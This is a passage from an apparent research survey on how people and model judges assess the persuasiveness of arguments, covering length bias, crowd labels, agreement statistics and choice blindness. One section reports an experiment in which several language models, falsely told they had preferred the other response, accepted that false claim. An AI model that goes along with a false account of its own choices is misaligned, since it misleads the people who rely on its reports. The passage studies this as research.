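Recent evidence on how length affects judgments of model-written text comes mostly from related tasks. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation with AI systems, found that judges favoured longer responses, with a length bias of 12.9% for humans and 17.3% for language models. A listener who wants help may have better reasons to like a long answer than a reader weighing an argument. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) treats length as a separate bias. When studying other biases, it keeps only pairs in which the longer response is at most twice the length of the shorter. That limit is much looser than the 30% at IBM, so length could still have a considerable effect.

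*CLEAR* (2025) comes closer to the subject because it examines arguments that language models had rewritten. It found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between the length of the original text and the change in its persuasion scores after rewriting. It did not ask people to choose between a long and a short argument, so this result doesn't show whether length affects such choices. The models also shortened the texts, from an average of 2,116 characters to 1,779, while using longer words, so a model's version is not always the longer one.

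Robinson and colleagues limited each turn in their debates to five sentences, for people and models alike. This stops a model from winning with a page of text, but five sentences can still contain 40 words or 150. A study of model-written arguments can easily check whether length affects the judgments by reporting how often the longer text won, as Potash and colleagues did for human-written arguments.

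## The reasons annotators give, and whether they explain the choice

In the 2016 study, workers usually chose the longer argument, but that doesn't show what they liked about it. They also had to explain each choice in writing, and Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of these explanations by hand. Facts, examples and logic came up often, and emotion and tone also appeared. A follow-up paper, *What makes a convincing argument?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016), sorted thousands more explanations into categories taken from the workers' own words instead of from a theory of good argument.

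### From explanations to labels

One of the pairs is again about compulsory physical education. The argument that blames inactivity for 112,000 deaths, which was preferred to a remark about rich children, lost this time to a longer text about health and teamwork. One worker wrote that the losing argument "used 'cuhz' and I was done reading because that sounds stupid". Another complained that it "only has one fact". A third mentioned its poor spelling and grammar, but none of the three questioned the death figure.

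Explanations like these often make several points at once. Habernal and Gurevych used software to split them into about 70,000 single-point units and identify the argument each was about. They drew up about 25 categories from pilot studies, then cut the list to 19. A new group of 776 workers sorted 26,000 of the units by answering a series of questions that narrowed down the category. Five workers sorted each unit without seeing the arguments it described, and the program MACE combined their answers.

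Habernal and Gurevych then removed 10,104 units in three steps:

- They dropped 3,859 units that explained nothing or that only repeated details of the topic. This eliminated two categories and left 17.
- They dropped 2,455 units that praised the losing argument or criticised the winning one.
- They dropped 3,790 units that contradicted another unit about the same argument, for example when one worker called it on topic and another called it off topic.

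Some of the units removed in the second step were probably software errors about which argument the worker meant, but others were probably concessions, such as "A2 is better written, but A1 has facts". Without these concessions, the corpus can't show cases where the clearer argument lost, which would best separate clarity from persuasiveness.

The finished corpus, UKPConvArg2, has labels for 9,111 pairs. About half (4,584) have a single label, and only 406 have four or more. To check the labels, Habernal and Gurevych showed other workers the original arguments with two sets of labels, the real set and one with some labels swapped at random. On 235 pairs, the workers picked the real set as the better explanation 82% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The labels therefore describe something that other readers can see in the arguments, but this check doesn't show whether they describe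 why the first reader made the choice.

### What the workers mentioned

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, re-analysed 736 of these pairs. The table gives the number of pairs with each label, and a pair can have more than one label.

| Reason | Pairs (of 736) |
|---|---|
| **About the winner** | |
| More details, facts or examples; better or deeper reasoning | 536 |
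| Clear, crisp or well written | 86 |
| Objective, or discusses other views | 79 |
| More credible or confident | 68 |
| Well thought through or smart | 39 |
| Sticks to the topic | 34 |
| Makes you think | 26 |
| **About the loser** | |
| No credible evidence or no facts | 115 |
| Only an opinion or a rant | 64 |
| Language or grammar problems, humour or sarcasm | 55 |
| Generally weak or vague | 50 |
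| Nonsense or confusing | 37 |
| Attacking or abusive | 34 |
| Unclear or hard to follow | 18 |
| Irrelevant reasons | 16 |
| Less or insufficient reasoning | 11 |
| Does not address the topic | 10 |

The most common label applies to 73% of the pairs, but it is too broad to settle the question about length. It covers the reasons of workers who found the reasoning better as well as those of workers who saw a longer text and wrote "more details". Separate labels for the amount of information and the quality of the reasoning would have been much more useful.

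Clarity comes up much less often. Workers called the winner clear or the loser unclear in at most 104 pairs (14%), a total that assumes no pair has both labels. Clarity may have influenced more choices than this suggests, because explanations were limited to 140 characters, enough for one or two points, and people tend to mention what stands out. A reader who easily understood both arguments had no reason to mention clarity, but might have rejected an argument that was hard to follow.

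None of the 17 labels means that an argument is false. Habernal and Gurevych grouped three of them (missing evidence, insufficient reasoning and irrelevant reasons) under the heading "Reasoning and factuality issues", but lacking facts is different from getting them wrong. The label "more credible or confident" doesn't identify false arguments either, because it combines trustworthiness with tone, and confident wording can hide an error. In one pair from the corpus, the workers called the winning argument more credible. It names "Our founding fathers, Thomas Edison, George Washington, Martin Luther King jr" as people who changed the world, which a strict reader could take to mean that Edison was a founding father.

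The gap is most likely due to the instructions, which told workers not to judge the truth of the proposition. A worker who spotted a false claim might not have mentioned it for that reason. But workers who never noticed a false claim wouldn't have mentioned one either, and few people would look up a death toll for a job that pays a few cents. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether accuracy affected the choices.

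### Comparing the reasons with expert ratings

Theories of argument list the qualities that make an argument good. Wachsmuth and colleagues wanted to know whether these match the reasons ordinary readers give. They used 304 arguments from the 2016 study that three experts had rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 dimensions. The three main dimensions are cogency (logical quality), effectiveness (rhetorical quality) and reasonableness (dialectical quality), and each has narrower dimensions below it. "Local" dimensions concern the premises, and "global" ones concern the argument's place in the wider debate.

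This list also omits truth. An argument is logically sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and few everyday arguments pass that test. The premises of a cogent argument therefore need only be acceptable, meaning worthy of belief.

In all 736 pairs, the experts had rated both arguments. For each dimension, Wachsmuth and colleagues checked whether the workers' winner had a higher average rating than the loser, a lower one or the same. They expressed the result as Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orderings match, which for data of this kind comes to

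τ = (C − D) / √(n(n − T))

Here n is the number of pairs, C is the number in which the winner had the higher rating, D is the number in which it had the lower one, and T is the number of ties. If the experts always rated the workers' winner higher, tau would be 1. The table gives tau for each dimension and, in the last column, Krippendorff's alpha between the experts' average ratings and those of a crowd who later rated the same arguments.

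| Dimension | What it asks | Tau with the workers' choice | Crowd–expert alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient? | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Local acceptability | Are the premises worthy of belief? | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Local relevance | Do they bear on the conclusion? | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Local sufficiency | Are they enough to draw the conclusion? | 0.61 | 0.18 |
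| Effectiveness | Does the argument persuade its audience? | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Credibility | Does it make the author worthy of trust? | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Emotional appeal | Does it make the audience more open? | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Clarity | Is the language correct and unambiguous, without straying from the issue? | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness | Does the language suit the issue? | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Arrangement | Do the points come in the right order? | 0.62 | 0.53 |
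| Reasonableness | Is the argument acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the debate? | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Global acceptability | Would the audience accept its use? | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Global relevance | Does it help people reach agreement? | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Global sufficiency | Does it rebut enough counterarguments? | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| Overall quality | How good is it in total? | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Overall quality matches the workers' choices best, with a tau of 0.64. Without ties, that would mean the experts rated the winner higher in 82% of pairs. Clarity has a tau of 0.44, or 72% on the same assumption, and only emotional appeal is lower. Ties may explain part of that gap, because tau can't reach 1 when experts give many pairs the same rating, but the clearer argument still often lost. The pairs came from the cleaned, strict corpus, so 0.64 is probably higher than a fresh sample of pairs would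 give.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also calculated these correlations for each label separately, and the results are often much higher. In the 18 pairs where workers called the loser unclear, the correlation with expert clarity was 0.91. In the 34 pairs where workers called the loser abusive, the correlation with global acceptability was 1.00. But Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that these values are inflated, especially for rare labels, because they used only the pairs that have a given label. A pair may lack a label because the reason doesn't apply, because nobody mentioned it, or because the cleaning removed it. People also tend to name a flaw when it is obvious, so the labelled pairs are the easy ones. The 0.91 for "unclear" is therefore not comparable with the 0.44 for clarity across all pairs.

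Even with this caveat, the labels don't closely match the dimensions. Workers' praise for the winner as clear or well written correlated at 0.68 with the experts' clarity ratings, slightly less than with their ratings for arrangement (0.73) or cogency (0.70). The complaint that the loser had no credible evidence correlated at only 0.52 with the experts' credibility ratings, which surprised Wachsmuth and colleagues. A good argument tends to be good in several ways, and a reader who likes it may praise whichever quality comes to mind first.

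The experts' ratings also show that the workers' reasons are a weak guide to absolute quality. Winners that workers called well thought through averaged 1.79 overall, below the middle of the scale. Arguments that workers called clear averaged 2.09 for clarity, and those they called unclear averaged 1.87. Workers often used "clear" to mean clearer than a rather similar text.

The crowd in the last column was 102 people, who gave each argument ten ratings per dimension. Wachsmuth and colleagues concluded that the crowd handled the task almost as well as experts. That is fair for overall quality (alpha 0.43) and clarity (0.42), since the range they cite for experts is only 0.27 to 0.51, but harder to defend for effectiveness (0.13). Effectiveness is the dimension closest to perceived persuasiveness, so either the experts were poor judges of what the crowd would find persuasive or the crowd understood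 the question differently. Combining the crowd's ratings with MACE instead of a simple average raised alpha to 0.31 for effectiveness but lowered it to 0.28 for clarity. Five ratings per argument were too few, since alpha with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one half of the crowd and 0.05 for the other.

### Reasons for judging model-written text

Posts on debate websites differ in obvious ways, such as spelling and relevance. Arguments by recent language models rarely have spelling mistakes or go off topic, so annotators have to find other reasons to prefer one over another.

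*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers an audience's beliefs and values, plans an argument around them, and then writes and revises it. To evaluate it, Hu used five methods, all with GPT-5-mini, to write an argument on each of 30 propositions. Three students of computer and data science ranked the five arguments by overall preference, with ties allowed, and gave a short explanation. ARGUS had the best average rank and the most first places.

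Self-Refine, one of the other methods, has the model criticise and revise its own draft. The students found its arguments logical but flat, and a typical comment was "correct but rigid". They felt the arguments explained what to do but didn't make readers want to do it. Another method, which plans before it writes, tended to use analogies and vivid narration. Hu takes this as a sign that storytelling contributes a lot to how persuasive people find a text.

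Hu also contrasts the students with model judges, which tend to emphasise complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while human readers may also value narrative and a natural tone. The paper's own scores weaken this contrast. The model judge, GPT-5.4, gave Self-Refine the lowest persuasiveness score of the five methods on all three sets of topics, but the highest or second-highest score for factual accuracy, which is very close to "correct but rigid". Hu doesn't count how often each reason appeared, so the contrast rests on an informal reading of the explanations.

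For the rankings, the paper reports an average tau of 0.242 between two students. Ties aside, two students put a pair of arguments in the same order about 62% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.24. The IBM study's kappa was higher, at 0.42, but its pairs were easier. Hu calls 0.242 a positive level of agreement for a subjective task. This much agreement shows that the students' rankings had something in common, but it is too low to treat one student's explanation as typical of readers in general.

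The instructions probably influenced the explanations as well. The criteria given to the students were structure and coherence, persuasiveness, and rhetorical technique such as concrete examples and quantitative evidence. A student who praised an argument's examples may have been repeating the instructions. Accuracy was not a criterion and the task included no fact-check, so the "correct" in "correct but rigid" was an impression. Hu admits that annotators can easily confuse a persuasive argument with one they already agree with.

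An earlier study, *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024), compared the reasons themselves. Nine language models were given pairs of arguments from the IBM collection and asked to choose the better argument and justify the choice. The researchers kept 30 pairs on which every model had picked the same winner as the human annotators, so only the justifications differed. For each of 204 pairs of justifications, three crowdsourced workers then judged which was more persuasive. Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56.

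Other workers had recorded whether each justification contained a contrast, meaning it explained what was wrong with the rejected argument, and whether it added anything new. Elaraby and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the persuasiveness ranking from these two features and length. Contrast mattered most, then length, then novelty. Among justifications of similar length, only contrast still distinguished the more persuasive from the less persuasive. The weak result for novelty may partly reflect poor measurement, because the workers' agreement on what counted as new was only 0.31. Agreement on contrast was 0.82 among workers who had passed a qualification test, but 0.17 among unscreened workers.

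The models date from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-4, so their ranking has little value today, but the study's comparison of justifications and choices is still useful. Elaraby and colleagues found no significant correlation between how persuasive a model's justifications were and how often it picked the argument that people had preferred. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. But Llama2-70B-chat wrote the most persuasive justifications and was worse than GPT-4 at picking the preferred argument on one of the two datasets, so writing persuasive justifications is at least partly a separate skill from predicting which argument people prefer.

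### Whether the stated reasons are the real causes

People may have the same weakness. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

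Randomizing the order of texts protects the ranking from order effects, but it doesn't make the explanations more accurate. An annotator who picks the second argument because it came second still has to give a reason, and can always give a generic one such as "more details".

Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice, so they were looking at the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that when people missed the swap, they often explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

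Faces are hard to describe, and little depends on choosing between them, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. One group rated general principles, and the other rated statements on current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a slip of paper glued to the survey came off, which reversed the meaning of two statements they were about to discuss. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

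When participants read their answers aloud, they noticed 34% of the reversals on principles and 49% of those on current issues. Even counting later claims to have felt that something was wrong, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Many went on to argue coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal the further their original answer was from neutral, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

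In an experiment, Wu applied the method to judgments of model-written text. Fifty people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific each picked the better response in each of 20 pairs written by chatbots. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one response, under a heading saying they had selected it. For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the response they had rejected.

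The participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. In one example, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which contained the false claim that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant's explanation drew entirely on this rejected response and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

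Wu sorted the explanations by source. Some drew on the swapped-in response on the screen, some drew on the response the person had originally chosen, and some were too vague to match either. The explanations that drew on the original choice suggest that people sometimes remember a real reason even when they don't report the swap.

The 91% probably overstates how often people were blind to the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation stated that this was not the chosen response, so participants who noticed but chose to just finish the task counted as blind. Nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The pairs were also easy to mix up, since the two responses only had to differ by more than about a tenth of their characters. Many preferences may also have been weak, because participants agreed with the existing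 labels for these pairs only 56% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for arguments on subjects people care about, as it was in the moral survey.

Wu also tested whether model judges do better, by having fifteen models choose a response and then telling them they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim. Some of them seem to have relied on their own written explanation, which was still in view. When the models first gave their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

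Researchers can also watch what annotators do. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read two responses before choosing, and finds that they are more likely to re-read the one they choose. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's explanation, but it is ambiguous, because people may re-read a response they already like or come to like it by re-reading. The study also recommends comprehension questions about the later parts of each response, to encourage annotators to finish both. The worker who stopped at "cuhz" would have failed such a question. That worker's explanation is unusually believable because the worker admits to not having read the rest.

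### What the reasons can still predict

Choice blindness experiments show that people can write a convincing explanation for a choice they did not make, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove what caused the choice. But someone who rejects an argument for its insults and then writes "A2 is abusive" has given the real reason. These experiments don't measure how often that happens, so they don't show that explanations of real choices are usually wrong.

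An annotator's explanation can also help predict choices when it doesn't give the real reason for the annotator's own choice. Annotators can notice that an argument lacks evidence without knowing why they prefer another one. If arguments without evidence regularly lose, researchers can use the lack of evidence to predict which arguments will lose. The results of Wachsmuth and colleagues support this. Their experts rated the overall quality of each argument on a scale instead of comparing pairs, and the ratings still matched most of the workers' choices. Similarly, in the study by Elaraby and colleagues, one group of workers recorded which justifications contained a contrast, and these records helped predict which justifications workers would find persuasive.

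In a fair test, the people who describe the texts must be different from the people who choose between them. The labels in UKPConvArg2 can't be used for such a test on their own pairs, because Habernal and Gurevych removed all praise for losing arguments and all criticism of winning ones when they cleaned the data. An argument labelled "more details" in a pair is therefore always the winner of that pair.

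A reason that predicts which argument wins may also not be what caused the choice. "More details" would predict the winner even if the workers had responded only to length. Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed would test whether that feature affects the choice. Elaraby and colleagues came close to this when they told a small model, Llama2-7B-chat, to write two sentences for its choice and two against the alternative. The average persuasiveness rank of its justifications, among nine sets, rose from 4.3 to 6.7, where higher is better. But the new justifications were also more detailed, and GPT-4, not people, ranked them.

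A researcher could easily run a more controlled test on the argument about physical education by changing "cuhz" to "because", showing the pair to new annotators and counting how many more of them choose that argument. Replacing the figure of 112,000 deaths with a correct one of similar size would also test whether accuracy affects the choice.

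## Three studies of model-written text: how the question changes agreement

A researcher can easily change one feature of an argument and keep the rest by asking a language model for the same argument in another style. Three studies did this and had people compare the arguments. Agreement beyond chance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.61, and the study with the lowest agreement still got a clear overall result.

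Two of the studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old, so their findings about how well models persuade are out of date. How people judge such texts is less likely to have changed.

### Arguments with different social appeals

In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) had two copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, argue about climate change. One copy played a skeptic and opened with "Climate change is a hoax". The other had one chance to change the skeptic's mind, with instructions to use one of nine social appeals. The skeptic then had to answer yes or no to whether it had changed its mind, and explain why.

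| Appeal | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Use logic and facts, and teach the skeptic about the dangers |
| Trust | Stress honesty and loyalty, and show a willingness to rely on the skeptic's judgment |
| Status | Show admiration, appreciation and respect |
| Support | Give sympathy, encouragement and emotional aid |
| Similarity | Mention only shared interests, motives and outlooks |
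| Identity | Appeal to a shared sense of community |
| Fun | Be witty and playful |
| Conflict | Argue angrily and disagree strongly |
| Power | Assert authority and show unwavering confidence |

A tenth set of arguments, the baseline, used none of these appeals. Software that detects the appeals in text could not distinguish the power arguments from the baseline, so Breum and colleagues left power out of the experiment with people.

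In that experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two arguments with different appeals side by side, in random order, and picked the more convincing one. Ten workers judged each pair and were paid $0.40 per judgment, roughly six times what Habernal and Gurevych had paid. Breum and colleagues added 10% more pairs as controls, in which one argument looked like a baseline argument but was obviously weak or invalid. They discarded the judgments of anyone who failed more than a quarter of the controls, which removed 16 people. This is a better check than the hidden test questions in the IBM study, because even a worker with unusual taste can recognize an obviously invalid argument.

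Agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. In a forced choice, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.76, where raw agreement is the share of worker pairs who chose the same argument. A nine-to-one split among ten workers gives 0.80, and an eight-to-two split gives 0.64. Kappa may be slightly lower for the real pairs, because the data may also include control pairs. Eight appeals and the baseline form 36 combinations, and five pairs of arguments for each, with ten workers per pair, make 1,800 judgments, but Breum and colleagues count 2,016. If the extra 216 come from control pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, kappa for the rest would be a little under 0.5.

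They then used the Bradley-Terry model to give each appeal a score. Knowledge scored highest by a wide margin, followed by status, trust and support. Conflict and identity scored poorly. The baseline also did well with people, probably because Llama 2 generates fact-based arguments unless told otherwise. Baseline arguments had a similarity score of 0.95 (maximum 1) with knowledge arguments and at most 0.77 with any other kind.

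The order of the appeals is more reliable than the distances between them, because the published scores use only pairs on which at least 80% of the workers agreed. Suppose ten workers judge each of five pairs that set knowledge against fun, favouring knowledge nine to one in three pairs and splitting evenly on the other two. Knowledge gets 37 of 50 votes, and its score is about 1.0 higher than fun's. Dropping the two even pairs leaves knowledge with 27 of 30 votes and widens the gap to 2.2. Breum and colleagues tried cut-offs from 50% to 90% and found that the order hardly changed, although trust rose and the baseline fell as the cut-off increased.

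A bigger problem is that the workers only saw arguments that had changed the simulated skeptic's answer. With a moderately stubborn skeptic, trust and support succeeded in more than half of the conversations and status in about 40%. Knowledge came next, and identity and conflict did worse than the baseline. The workers therefore compared typical trust arguments with the minority of conflict arguments that had succeeded. If the arguments that sway Llama 2 also tend to sway people, this selection favored the weaker appeals and made the differences between appeals look smaller than they are. It would also have favored knowledge over trust, since a larger share of the knowledge arguments had been excluded. If Llama 2's reactions have little to do with people's, the selection was close to random and did little harm. Breum and colleagues could have settled this by also showing workers some of the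 failed arguments. They left these out to keep the comparison between people and the model fair, and they list this as a limitation.

The selection may also have favoured longer arguments. Successful arguments were slightly longer than unsuccessful ones with the same appeal, and arguments using the appeals that worked best on the skeptic were longer on average. Breum and colleagues describe no limit on the difference in length between paired arguments, so some of the workers' agreement may come from judging by length.

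### Rewrites that sound more or less persuasive

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) took short texts written by people and had a model rewrite each one, half to sound more persuasive than the original and half to sound less persuasive. GPT-4 wrote half of the rewrites, LLaMA3 a third and the smaller Mixtral the rest. The resulting collection, Persuasive-Pairs, contains 2,697 pairs of an original and its rewrite.

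The originals are 75 to 300 characters long and come from five sources: news articles containing propaganda techniques, clickbait on Twitter, chats in which one person asks another to donate to charity, US presidential debates, and ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Few of these texts are full arguments, so agreement on Persuasive-Pairs can't be compared directly with agreement on the 2016 web arguments.

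Annotators chose the text that used more persuasive language and said whether it used marginally, moderately or heavily more. They could not choose a tie, so the scale has six points, from −3 to 3 without a zero. The instructions were to judge whether the language showed an attempt to persuade, not whether it persuaded the annotator, and to ignore spelling and grammar, which would have ruled out the complaint about "cuhz".

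In one pair, the politician John Boehner says that the Republican Party "is kind of taking a nap somewhere". In LLaMA3's less persuasive version, the party seems to be in a state of dormancy. All three annotators called the original heavily more persuasive.

Krippendorff's alpha for the whole collection was 0.61, but it differed between parts of it:

- Pairs with a rewrite by LLaMA3 had higher agreement than those by GPT-4 or Mixtral.
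- Clickbait and the donation chats had the highest agreement of the five sources.
- For all three models, agreement was higher when the rewrite was meant to be less persuasive than when it was meant to be more persuasive.

The difference between the two directions probably arises because it is easier to make a persuasive text dull than to make it more persuasive. Pauli and colleagues chose originals that already contained persuasive language, and found that models tone it down when asked for a plain paraphrase. Annotators who judged a batch of plain paraphrases by LLaMA3 put the originals ahead by an average of 1.13 points. Asking for a less persuasive version therefore reinforces what the model already tends to do, while asking for a more persuasive one works against this tendency and can produce a text close to the original.

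The annotators' choices fit this explanation. When the model had tried to reduce persuasive language, the kappa between the majority choice and the intended direction was at least "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale for every model and source. When the model had tried to add persuasive language, agreement was lower for most sources and no better than chance for the ChangeMyView comments. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon in these comments made the task harder for both the models and the annotators.

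Length may explain why agreement was highest for LLaMA3. The models were told to keep to the original length, but LLaMA3 strayed furthest from it, and its less persuasive versions in particular were shorter. The difference in length alone predicted the annotators' average scores with a rank correlation of 0.39. A program trained on the texts reached 0.85, so the annotators were responding to much more than length. Still, length was an easy clue in some pairs.

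### Messages for women and for men

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, studied whether models write differently to women than to men. They asked 13 models for short persuasive messages and political arguments. Each request had two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender. For example, one pair asked for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. A model judge, GPT-4o, compared the two texts on 19 features of style. It scored texts for women as warmer, more polite and more concerned with relationships, and texts for men as more direct and goal-oriented.

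To check the judge, people compared 150 pairs of messages and 140 pairs of arguments written by one of the models, Llama 3.3. They answered two questions per pair, because nineteen would have been exhausting. For messages, they chose which one sounded "warmer, more emotional, more caring in tone or more focused on togetherness", and which sounded more practical, direct or focused on facts and goals. They could answer "the same" only if they saw no difference, however slight. The instructions told them to judge the language rather than its effect on them, so a message they found embarrassingly emotional should still count as the more emotional one.

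The answers confirmed the model judge's finding. For both messages and arguments, people picked the text for a woman as warmer significantly more often, and the text for a man as more practical. But they agreed poorly on individual pairs. The paper reports alphas from 0.09 to "20.2". Alpha can't exceed 1, so the second number is probably a misprint for 0.202.

One pair shows why agreement was so low. Both messages suggest starting a garden together and open with almost the same sentence about a fun and rewarding experience that brings the couple closer. The first then mentions stronger bonds and lasting memories, and the second mentions watching "our love bloom alongside our garden". The second has more romantic words and the first says more about working side by side, so two careful readers could easily disagree about which is warmer. The question makes disagreement more likely by joining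 several qualities with "or", since an annotator who thinks of emotion may choose the second message and one who thinks of togetherness may choose the first.

A study can find a clear overall result even when its annotators agree on single pairs no more often than chance predicts. Suppose each annotator has a 60% probability, on any pair, of picking the text for a woman as warmer. Two annotators then agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, which is what chance predicts when both pick that text 60% of the time, so alpha is 0. But if they each judge 150 pairs, about 180 of their 300 answers will favour the text for a woman. If both texts were equally likely to be picked, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

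The totals therefore support a claim about how Llama 3.3 writes on average, but they don't show which text in a particular pair is warmer. That would be a serious weakness in a study that needed the individual answers, for example to train a program to recognise warm language.

Annotators may also have found a text warmer when it identified the reader as a woman, because they associate women with warmth. This explanation for the totals is harder to rule out. Words that identify the reader's gender appear in 98% of the arguments written for women and 73% of those written for men. One argument against a carbon tax begins "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting". When Pauli and colleagues replaced the gendered words with neutral ones, the model judge's scores hardly changed, but they report no such test with people. The messages are better evidence, since only 11% to 13% of them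 contain such words and the pattern was significant there too.

### Testing the explanations

The table puts the three designs side by side.

| | Breum and colleagues | Pauli and colleagues, 2024 | Pauli and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in a pair | Two arguments with different appeals | An original and a rewrite | Two answers to nearly the same request |
| Question | Which is more convincing? | Which uses more persuasive language, and by how much? | Which is warmer? Which is more practical? |
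| Possible answers | Two | Six, in order | Two, or "the same" |
| Annotators per pair | Ten | Three | Two for messages, three for arguments |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.52 | Alpha 0.61 | Alpha from 0.09 to probably 0.20 |

The number of annotators does not explain the differences. Kappa and alpha describe how well individuals agree, so adding more people of the same kind leaves them about the same. More people do make the group's average more stable. If individual agreement is r, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k annotators as

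kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The estimated reliability of the combined answers is about 0.92 for ten workers with a kappa of 0.52, 0.82 for three annotators with an alpha of 0.61, and only 0.43 for three with an alpha of 0.20. The individual workers in the 2023 study agreed somewhat less than the Persuasive-Pairs annotators, but their combined answers were probably more reliable.

The gap between 0.61 and 0.20 can't be due to one study asking about wording and the other about effect, because annotators in both were told to judge the language and disregard its effect on them. Breum and colleagues asked which argument was more convincing, which is closer to a question about effect, and their kappa was much nearer to 0.61 than to 0.20. But alpha was only 0.188 when Robinson and colleagues asked about persuasiveness in debates, and 0.118 in STATe-of-Thoughts, another study of model-written arguments.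 Asking about wording may still increase agreement, since anyone can count emotional words, whereas being convinced depends on prior beliefs. None of the three studies put both questions to the same people about the same pairs, so they can't show by how much.

Annotators also had to look for different things in the wording. For Persuasive-Pairs, they made an overall judgment with a guide that listed techniques such as loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to authority. The 2026 questions were about warmth and practicality. Warmth may be harder to agree on than persuasive language, or the combined questions may have made agreement harder, but the results can't show which.

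The scale definitely makes a difference. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, alpha was much higher when small disagreements counted less than large ones (ordinal alpha) than when all counted the same (nominal alpha). Pauli and colleagues print the scores for five sample pairs from the 2024 collection:

| Pair | Scores from the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Story about a brewery | −2, −3, −3 |
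| ChangeMyView comment | 1, 2, 2 |
| Boehner on his party | −3, −3, −3 |
| Debate answer on the economy | −2, −3, −3 |
| Request to donate | 2, 3, 3 |

For these fifteen scores, ordinal alpha is 0.81 and nominal alpha is 0.29. If only the choice of text counts, not the size of the difference, alpha is 1, because the annotators chose the same text in every pair. These five pairs show how much alpha depends on how it is calculated, though they were picked as illustrations and are not typical of the collection. The published alpha of 0.61 is ordinal. A nominal alpha for the same data would almost certainly be lower, while an alpha for the choice alone could be lower or higher.

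The version of alpha used for the 2026 figures is not stated. With only three possible answers, near misses can do less to raise the figure. But moderate agreement doesn't require a finer scale, since Breum and colleagues got 0.52 from a choice between two arguments.

Persuasive-Pairs also selected its annotators in ways that favoured agreement. Pauli and colleagues required a degree in the arts or humanities, gave annotators four practice pairs with feedback and included questions on which people in a pilot had largely agreed. They also discarded and repeated any set of answers whose kappa with another annotator's set was 0.20 or less. In total they repeated 15.9% of the annotations, using people who had done well before. Agreement as low as in the 2026 study would probably have failed the kappa test most of the time. The 0.61 is therefore partly a result of removing sets of answers that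 disagreed.

The remaining annotators were also few and well practised. Only 18 people contributed to the final collection. At 90 pairs per batch, it contains 30 batches, and one person completed 24 of them, about four fifths of all the pairs. The alpha therefore partly reflects how well a small group had learned to apply one guide. In the 2026 study, seven volunteers judged the messages and eleven crowdsourced workers judged the arguments. The workers needed the same kind of degree, so the degree requirement can't explain why they agreed so much less. The paper describes no comparable rule for rejecting answers that disagreed.

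Selection can greatly increase agreement. Elaraby and colleagues found that screened workers agreed far more than unscreened ones about whether a text contained a contrast. Selection is less likely to explain the whole gap here, because about 84% of the Persuasive-Pairs annotations passed the checks the first time, although passing required a kappa of only just over 0.20.

The difference between the two texts is the explanation with the most evidence behind it. Alpha compares the disagreement about each pair with the spread of answers over all pairs. If the answers are numbers and alpha weights each disagreement by its squared size, it is approximately

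variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance of annotators' errors)

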